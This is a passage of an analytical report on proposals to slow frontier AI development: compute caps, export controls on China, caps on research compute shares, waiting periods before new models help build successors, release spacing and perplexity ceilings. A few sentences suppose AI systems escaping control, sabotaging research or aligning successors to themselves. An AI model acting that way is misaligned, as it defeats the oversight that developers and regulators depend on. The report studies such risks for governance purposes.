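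The effect of further training is easier to see. According to Epoch AI, Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 139.4 on the ECI in April 2025. A version with further training in reasoning, released in July, scored 145.3. Epoch AI lists about 4.8 × 10^24 operations of training compute for both. At the usual 1.4 points a month, the six-point difference equals about four months of progress at the frontier. The compute figures are approximate and may miss some of the later training, which a developer under a narrow cap would want to leave uncounted.

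Together these effects are large. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025 with about a fifth of the training compute. If Nardo's schedule counted only raw operations, Kimi K2 Thinking would be legal in 2026, but the much weaker GPT-4 would not be legal until 2029.

### A fixed global cap

A treaty that Andrea Miotti helped to draft is stricter. It would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, Nardo's limit for 2022. Companies would therefore have to withdraw GPT-4 and many later models, as well as delay their successors. Developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would have to show that they met requirements such as security measures and outside audits.

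The treaty sets no schedule for raising its cap. Member states would review the cap at least once a year, and according to the draft, dangerous AI is expected to need less compute as algorithms improve, so the obvious revision would be to lower it. To hold effective compute constant while algorithms improve 3.5 times a year, the members would have to lower the cap more than 500-fold in five years, to about 2 × 10^21 operations. A cluster of ten H100s could complete a run of that size in about six days. Inspectors can find a run that occupies a huge data centre for months, but they could hardly find one that fits in a cupboard. AI Impacts similarly argues that monitoring every run above 10^26 operations is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20.

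Even if the limit does not change, the number of developers who can exceed it grows. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 will have done so by the end of 2028, if past trends continue and regulation does not discourage developers. They also considered a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, so the number for a regulator to inspect would be stable. But such a threshold cannot limit how fast training compute grows, because it rises along with the largest run.

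A rising cap restricts developers less and keeps the permitted runs large enough to detect. It also slows AI progress less, because capability would continue to grow through both compute and algorithms. The treaty draft is closer to a halt. An international agency could lift its ban once there was compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft's overhang could be far larger than Nardo's. If training compute otherwise grew 4.5 times a year, unrestricted runs after five years would use about 1,850 times as much compute as a fixed cap set at the current frontier, and the gap would be larger if the cap started below the frontier. To address this, the draft would require countries to report large concentrations of chips and to practise stopping a dangerous run, but it would also let a country withdraw with six months' notice.

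### Export controls on China

No government has yet capped the growth of training runs. The closest test of such a cap is the controls the United States has placed on exports of advanced chips and chip design tools to China since 2022. These limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, so they restrict experiments and customer services as well as training.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Most of China's compute comes from Chinese chipmakers and from foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's largest models of 2025, was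 trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a thirtieth of its estimate for Grok 4.

Smugglers have evaded the export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's count, or about a quarter by ChinaTalk's, which includes compute rented abroad. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

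Despite having far less compute, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that their best models trailed the best American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar statistical method and includes some tests that developers cannot see in advance. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, compared with about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months. On hacking tasks, it was about four months behind.

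Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and said it was comparable to the best American models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reported. British and American government testers found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

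Some other measures show almost no gap. Stanford's AI Index compared scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Business Today (2026) reported that the best American model led by 2.7% in March, and Stanford concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A small percentage lead on Arena can still represent months of progress, and people voting on everyday questions may not notice when a model is better at long or difficult tasks. The gap of six to eight months is therefore the better guide to how a compute limit affects capability.

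Measuring a gap in months can also mislead, because when the frontier moves faster, a follower can be the same number of months behind but further behind in capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which would have taken nearly six months to close at the older rate of 1.4 points a month.

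### What the Chinese gap implies for a cap

A steady gap in months means that Chinese models have been improving about as fast as American ones. If the controls had held Chinese developers to 80% of the American speed, the gap would have grown by 2.4 months every year, or nearly ten months between late 2022 and late 2026. The measurements show no increase that large, but they range from 4 to 14 months, so a smaller one could go undetected. A large shortage of compute seems to have put Chinese developers behind without much reducing their rate of improvement.

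This is weaker evidence against slowing AI with a compute cap than it may seem, because Chinese developers were following others. They could learn from American products and published research which methods worked, and avoid repeating many of the failures. They could also use *distillation*, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with another House committee, which concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees were arguing for tighter restrictions, so they had reason to stress this. But if they are even partly right, the Chinese compute totals leave out some American compute that contributed to Chinese models. A global cap would also hold back the leaders, so followers would have less to copy.

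The comparison is also flawed in the opposite direction, because export controls limit a developer's whole supply of chips. A company under a cap only on the size of training runs could still use a growing supply of chips for experiments, so the cap would hinder its work on algorithms less than export controls hinder a Chinese developer's.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls and an American crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the gap widens mainly because distillation has become harder, the small gap of earlier years is weak evidence of how well AI can advance on limited compute.

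## Caps on the share of computing power spent on research

A limit on the size of training runs leaves most research compute unrestricted, so some proposals instead cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D (research, experiments and training meant to make models more capable). Under such a cap, a company keeps its chips running but moves many of them to other work, mainly serving customers and safety research.

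A slowdown is much cheaper if the chips keep running, because a company has to pay for most of them anyway. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position could quickly shift chips away from research and sell much of the freed capacity. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and Gan suggests that chips set up for training might be an example.

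### Floors for customers and safety research

In early August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project proposed two minimums for how American companies use their compute. At least, say, 70% would go to external inference (running finished models for customers) and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities R&D. Outside auditors would check the shares, and the government would measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the minimums. A high enough minimum for inference would slow development by itself. The group added the safety minimum so that some of the compute freed from capabilities R&D would go towards reducing risk.

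A safety floor requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. That is hard because companies know far more about their projects than a regulator does, and most research probably advances both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether a company publishes the work rather than what it is for. A company would have little reason to use the compute reserved for safety on capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors.

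If a company had to release all its code, its researchers might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments and so learn less about the systems that matter. As a compromise, the group would require companies to publish results and code by default, but exempt some code in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exemptions, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure that companies still published any capabilities advance. The exemptions weaken the incentive somewhat, because a company can make better use of a published result than rivals who cannot see the code around it.

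The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. It would rise once the rules were producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. The AI Futures Project considers audits a competitive alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company could gain from any capabilities insights, and adjust the floor accordingly. This would protect more secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

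### Larsen and Dean's ceiling

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a direct ceiling on capabilities R&D. They would count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They admit that they have no precise definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with internal compute that isn't counted.

Their example is a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, 19% on serving customers, 4% on filters that check for misuse and 4% on other research, with 7% idle. The shift cuts capabilities R&D to 19% and raises customers' share to 51%, and the filters and other research to 11% each. The ceiling also covers the compute used for any customer conversations the company trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the shift and 20% after it.

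These shares are illustrative, but they resemble what little is known about Anthropic. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending, and safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities research also starts at about 6% of research compute.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year. They would use that year to put a more durable regime in place. They published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

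The AI Futures Project has a simulation for forecasts of this kind, the AI Futures Model, which relates compute and labour to the speed of software progress. When the project modelled the August floors, it assumed that companies would adopt them on reaching "Automated Coder", the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety work would raise capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities R&D. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research group Forethought, estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

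### From a smaller share to a slower pace

Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.45 for R&D compute, gives a rough check. Cutting the share from 64% to 20% leaves 31% of the R&D compute. If labour is unaffected, algorithmic progress continues at 0.3125^0.45, or about 59% of its former speed. If AI systems do all the labour and the company cuts their compute in the same proportion, progress falls to about 31%. The table also applies the AI Futures Project's estimate in reverse, assuming that it holds for cuts as well as increases and that R&D compute is the relevant quantity.

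| Cut in capabilities share | Speed if labour is unaffected | Speed at "ten times the compute, five times as fast" | Speed if labour falls equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% to 20% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| 64% to 15% | 52% | 36% | 23% |
| 64% to 10% | 43% | 27% | 16% |

People still do part of the research, so for now the effect should lie between the formula's two extremes. A company could also protect its AI labour by running fewer experiments, or protect its largest training run. If final training took a tenth of R&D compute before the cut, as Calero's estimate suggests, keeping that run at full size under a 20% cap would use almost a third of the remaining R&D compute. All other R&D would have less than a quarter of the compute it had before.

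The length of the delay depends on how much progress is left when the cap begins. At 52% of full speed, progress that would have taken a year takes about 23 months. The formula therefore gives about the same one-year delay as Larsen and Dean if labour is unaffected and the explosion would otherwise have come a year after the cap began. If the explosion were only three months away, the same cap would delay it by less than three months.

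### A fixed share of a growing stock

These calculations hold the company's total compute constant, but in practice it grows quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The table shows a company whose compute starts at 100 units and grows at that rate.

| Years after the cut | Total compute | R&D compute at 64% | R&D compute at 20% | Share that would hold R&D at 20 units |
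|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 220 | 141 | 44 | 9% |
| 2 | 484 | 310 | 97 | 4% |
| 3 | 1,065 | 681 | 213 | 2% |

After about 18 months, the capped company has as much research compute as it had before the cut. If its total compute doubled every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, this would take ten months. The cap still holds research compute to less than a third of what the company would otherwise use, but research would stay at its new, slower pace only if the cap kept falling.

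In Gan's model, growth in the stock of chips shortens the delay from a cap. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The speed of research depends on the square root of R&D compute and on the capability of the AI doing the research, so halving the research share cuts the speed to 71% of what it would otherwise be. With a constant stock of chips, the company would finish 7.5 months late. If the stock doubles every six months, it finishes only 4.1 months late, because it has many more chips by the later stages. With the same doubling, cutting the share from 64% to 15% causes a delay of about nine months, fairly close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.

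*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* points to a starker result, because in its model long-run progress depends only on how fast compute grows. A cap at a constant share reduces R&D compute once, then lets it grow as fast as before. At the growth rate in the table, this would put a company permanently about 18 months behind its former path without lowering its long-run rate of progress. But the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips, so it may not apply in the period when a cap would matter most.

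If the cap ended and a company returned from 20% to 64%, it would have 3.2 times as much research compute almost at once, and by the AI Futures Project's estimate its research would run a little over twice as fast. The jump in compute would be the same however long the cap had lasted. If regulators had instead held research at 20 units while the total stock grew, the table implies a 34-fold jump after three years. A constant share therefore restrains research less over time than a fixed amount does, but it leads to a smaller jump when the cap ends.

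Forethought makes a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal, which would pause software progress while compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would go about 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. It is unsure which approach is safer, partly because large models that reason in plain language may be easier to understand than smaller ones that do not.

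Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that slowing research works much better than only delaying training runs, because the methods researchers find during a delay add to the overhang, and China could steal them.

### Calero's layered cap

Calero would limit the total compute each company may use for R&D in a year, rather than the share of its compute that goes to R&D. The limit would count the operations in all of a company's R&D, including failed runs, and regulators could raise or lower it as evidence came in. Just below the cap, a company would pay a tax that rose with its R&D compute, and the threshold for the tax would be high enough to exempt small developers. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous run. A company would get a larger allowance if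 it won approval for its case that it could manage faster progress safely.

A hard cap suits dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, such as a model escaping control, while a tax suits disruption that grows gradually. As research becomes more productive, companies will pay more tax to do more of it. This releases some of the overhang but makes the tax less effective at slowing progress.

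Calero argues against other instruments largely because chips should be kept running. A flat tax on tokens, the units of text that models process, would raise the price of all AI use, but most of the danger from misuse or loss of control comes from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones. The tax would slow research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it, and it would discourage uses that help workers as well as those that replace them. Calero prefers a tax that rises with a model's capability, and only for managing unemployment.

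A moratorium on new data centres would restrict customers as much as researchers. It would also restrict specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which have scientific and economic benefits and pose little risk. Unlike a share cap, however, it would stop the total stock of computing power from growing. A six-month pause on large training runs is too short to add time in the critical window.

An absolute cap restrains only the companies large enough to reach it, so followers can catch up with the leaders. Calero acknowledges that this makes some risks worse. A share cap applies equally to smaller companies, so it does more to preserve the leader's advantage. Under Calero's absolute cap, a company could also gain by splitting into several, each with its own allowance, so regulators would have to count related companies together. Both kinds of cap give companies a reason to label research as something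 else. Neither stops a company from using methods that others publish, so Calero thinks a limit on the whole field might be necessary.

### Whether customers should give up compute instead

The AI Futures Project would move compute from research to customers, as would Larsen and Dean. Gan asks whether a company should instead move compute from customers to safety and leave capabilities research at full speed. In Gan's main scenario, capabilities research starts with 50% of compute, customers with 45% and safety with 5%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety, most of it early on, lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also slows research lowers it by less than one further percentage point, for the same loss of services to customers.

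Slowing research does so little better because it also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would free once it was finished. If those chips could not serve customers, the second delay would not matter to them, and taking compute from research would be worthwhile too.

This challenges the view that extra time should be the main benefit of a cap, but the scenario favours safety compute. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats the probabilities as assumptions, not forecasts. The answer also reverses when capabilities research takes more than 64% of compute. Gan believes that Anthropic is above this level because at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. This is uncertain because some of that 73% went to things other than capabilities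 research, and Gan's own upper figure of 38% for paying customers would leave only 62% for everything else, which is below the 64% threshold.

### How research could continue under a cap

With the August floors, a company would have 5% of its compute for capabilities R&D. By Greenblatt's formula, it would progress at about 32% of the speed it would have with 64% of its compute, if labour is unaffected. Safety research often makes models more capable too, and including the gains that the AI Futures Project expects from it raises the figure to 43%.

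Larsen and Dean's broader definition closes this gap, but it would count much of a company's safety research against its capabilities allowance, so the company might do less of it. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. If it does, the rule may cost customers much more or less than the regulator expected.

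A company that knows a cap is coming can also generate artificial training data in advance. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the biggest weaknesses of even a complete halt to research. Starting the cap at short notice would leave less time to stockpile data. Data made by an older model would probably lose value as the company moved on to harder tasks.

A company under a cap could pay another firm to generate data or grade a model's attempts at tasks. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data. Calero would count outside compute towards the cap if the company controls it and the results help its R&D.

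Customers are another source of data. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve them rises from 19% to 51%, so the company would see far more of what people ask for and where its models fail. The AI Futures Project would ban training on customer data. Larsen and Dean would allow it but count the compute behind the conversations used for training towards the cap, which gives a company some reason to choose only the most useful ones. Neither rule prevents engineers from fixing problems that customers report. Customers' payments also help to buy the next generation of chips.

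### Slowing most when it matters least

The AI Futures Project's own main criticism is that a constant share gains most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, where time is least valuable. Under Gan's formula, if a company cuts its research share from 64% to 20%, the first six months' worth of full-speed progress takes 9.6 months, but the last six months' worth takes only 7.4. By the end, the company is advancing at 84% of the speed of an unrestricted company at the same capability.

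The real pattern may be less unfavourable, because Gan assumes compute has the same influence on research throughout. If AI takes over more of the labour and runs on the capped compute, the effect of a given cut moves from the 59% in the worked example towards 31%. Time at low capability also has some value when security is poor, because competitors then have only less capable models to steal or copy. A regulator could correct for the remaining problem by lowering the cap as measured capability rises, or by tying it to estimates of risk.

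The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its forecasters' median estimates put between 2027 and 2030, but in August its members disagreed about whether to start immediately. An early cap would delay that milestone more than it would lengthen the more dangerous period after it. If governments wait, however, they may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed it. All the members supported trying a moderate version immediately, such as a safety floor of 5–20%, so that companies and auditors could learn how to run a stricter one.

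Another remedy is to pair the cap with a rule that takes effect more slowly, such as one that makes companies use older models for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better than such a rule. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and the rule has more of its effect in the long term.

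## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period bars a company from using a newly trained model in its own capabilities research for a set time, during which researchers keep using the previous model. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up the research that produces the next. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

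### A worked cycle

Suppose a company has just trained a model that lets its researchers build the next one in 360 days, and that every new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the following generations take 180 days, 90 days, 45 days and so on.

With a 14-day wait, researchers spend the first 14 days of each generation working at half the speed the new model would allow, so they lose seven days. That adds 2% to a generation that takes a year, but more than 60% to one that takes 11 days. The table shows how many days each generation takes, treating nine months as 270 days.

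| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 367 | 390 | 495 |
| 2 | 180 | 187 | 210 | 315 |
| 3 | 90 | 97 | 120 | 180 |
| 4 | 45 | 52 | 75 | 135 |
| 5 | 23 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 68 |
| Total | 709 | 751 | 870 | 1,283 |

With the longer waits, new models eventually arrive before the company is allowed to use the previous ones. Under the 60-day wait, this happens in the fifth generation, and for a while researchers have to work with a model two generations behind the newest.

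Without a wait, each generation keeps taking half as long as the last, and an endless series of them would fit into 720 days. With a 60-day wait, the speed of research over the next 60 days depends only on models that already exist. Outsiders could test those models and see an acceleration coming.

Real models won't double research speed every time. As long as generations take longer than the wait, the wait delays each one by its own length multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). If a new model speeds research up by only a tenth, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about five days.

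### From two weeks to nine months

Anthropic announced its own waiting period on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. The company may lengthen the wait over time.

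Amodei suggested that legislation set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the difference between the two figures as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and rivals.

The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait in August, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI R&D. In its modelling, this rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels, than reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. That addresses the main weakness of a constant cap on research compute. The rule also has little effect if AI does not speed up its own development much, so people who expect little speedup have less reason to object.

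The group sees two further advantages in the nine-month rule. The rule would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, giving society more time to respond.

The shorter waits would delay AI milestones by a few months at most, according to estimates Lifland made with the AI Futures Project's simulation. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every small improvement to a model from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

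Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two hoped for in the September essay.

Häggström made a simpler calculation. If six more generations lead to an AI system that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, six 14-day waits gain 84 days. The gain in the worked cycle is only 42 days, because research continues with the older model during the waits. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, and objects that Amodei will not adopt even the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Lifland, however, considers the 14-day rule useful practice.

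### Which models have to wait

Anthropic's rule covers a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law covers one with "significantly greater capabilities". An auditor would need a more precise test. The test could require a minimum gain on a capability index, but the threshold is hard to choose. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores vary so much between apparent versions of the same model that a one-point threshold could cover a model that was no better. A five-point threshold could miss more than three months of progress at the ECI's older rate.

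If the rule compared each model only with the one before it, a company could avoid ever waiting by making a series of small improvements. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any saved version was substantially more capable than that earlier model. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would be penalized, and models below a fixed level of capability would not have to wait.

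elifland and romeo describe another version, in which researchers may use any model that is no more capable than those the company had trained a given number of months earlier. Nobody would have to decide which improvements are significant, and a company could immediately use a new model that was cheaper but no more capable. This version still depends on capability tests, however, and a company would gain from a low score.

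Developers also often keep improving a model after its main training, so it can be unclear when training ends. Under annawang's proposal, the waiting period starts when the company files a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. Every later version needs its own hash and its own wait. The company may continue training during the wait. annawang decided against pausing training as well, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate during the pause.

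### Which work is exempt

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter article about Amodei's essay, that Anthropic can use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day waiting period. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to evade. annawang would allow only safety testing, except in an emergency, when an auditor could permit the use of one named version in one specific incident, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

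A broad exemption lets safety researchers benefit from the best model straight away, but it could also give access to sensitive systems to a model that nobody has fully tested. If waiting is meant to show whether a model is trustworthy, exempting security work is risky, and annawang's narrower rule is safer.

Exempt work is also hard to separate from forbidden work. A model that fixes a security flaw in a training cluster may make the cluster more reliable for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean face the same problem with their compute cap, and they count experimenting on algorithms and generating or filtering training data as capabilities work.

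The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI R&D. Another possibility is to let new models do safety research, but only within a fixed share of compute and with the company publishing the results. Lifland points out that auditors would also have to monitor the company's chips, because the company could otherwise run a forbidden model on unmonitored ones.

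A company that mislabels its work could use a better model at most two weeks early under Anthropic's rule, but up to nine months early under the AI Futures Project's. The longer wait therefore needs much clearer rules about which work it covers.

### Whether older models are good enough

Gould and Bostock attribute the modest delays in their results to older models being only slightly behind. METR's pilot gives some idea of the difference: people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. If that applied to all research labour, algorithmic progress would be 1.38 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. A 60-day wait would then delay each generation by about 17 days, and a 14-day wait by about four. The pilot covered a single task, so the true figures could be quite different.

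The effect also depends on how much AI contributes to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's assessment that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, even a ban on all AI assistance would leave the company at about 59% of its current speed, and a two-week wait can cause only a small part of that slowdown. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains much of the acceleration, the wait would slow progress even less.

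Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Researchers restricted to an older model would then lose much more than they do now, because AI would be doing nearly all the labour.

For now, a short wait may change almost nothing. If a company already tests a model for two weeks before giving it to its researchers, a 14-day rule adds no delay. Staff can also use the wait to prepare experiments for the new model and start them all on the fifteenth day.

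Even then, a mandatory wait would stop the company from skipping the tests when it was in a hurry. annawang would start with a wait of 10 days, which may be enough to find obvious faults. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. The wait could therefore rise to 90 days.

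### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic has also delayed its next model in a different way, by moving the start of pretraining back at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

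Anthropic used the time to move staff. Dozens of technical employees had already left the main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some senior leaders, were following. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. Parekh reports that Amodei calls all these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

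Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two judgements can both be true, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival while its researchers can keep improving the methods they will use when training starts. Moving more than 100 people out of capabilities work could slow research more than the late start does.

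### Spacing releases by the calendar

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* makes a related proposal that companies agree on a minimum interval between their own public frontier releases. They would add two weeks at first and another two after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Minor updates would not count. Companies would spend the extra time on outside testing and safety reports, and could shorten the intervals if a competitor broke the agreement.

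Release dates are public, so anyone can check, without access to a company's computers, whether it has waited long enough. By contrast, only insiders know when a company finished training a model or first used it for research. Someone would still have to decide which releases were large enough to count.

The gradual increase may be too slow. A company that releases a frontier model every six weeks would wait eight weeks for the next one, then ten, then twelve. It would complete its first 12-week interval after 30 weeks, but its first 24-week interval only after 144 weeks, or nearly three years. If AI automates its own research in 2027, the waiting period would still be far below the higher ceiling.

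A greater weakness is that spacing out public releases does not slow the feedback loop, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes preventing this by letting companies use only publicly released models for internal R&D. Brinton found that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's index between late February and late September 2026. That is roughly three and a half months of progress at the ECI's older rate.

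Brinton does not think this rule would slow AI enough by itself. Combined with spaced releases, it would prevent a company from using a new model in research before a public date. But it would also give companies a reason to release models early. In November, Anthropic was holding back new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Under Brinton's rule, it would have had to keep those models out of its own research or release them before the filters were ready.

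## Ceilings on how well a model predicts text

A ceiling on model quality restricts how good a model a company may build, while a waiting period restricts how the company uses a finished model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such ceilings partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". To score a model on a whole text, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each token that actually came next, and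 average the results. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. The last token, with a probability of 0.1, accounts for half of the total loss.

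OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's own code, or a perplexity of about 2.7. This is for the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code or being helpful.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program that can predict which tokens are likely can give them short codes and store a text in fewer bits. At GPT-3.5's log-perplexity, OpenAI's code would take about 1.4 bits per token. Pachocki thinks that a model's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), he also argues that benchmarks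 soon go out of date, while perplexity has been the same measure for years and has reliably predicted new abilities.

The table combines the figures in KIberblick's article with several from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese news summary. The last column lists the abilities Pachocki links to each level.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
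| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.5 | – |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.5 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.4 | – |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
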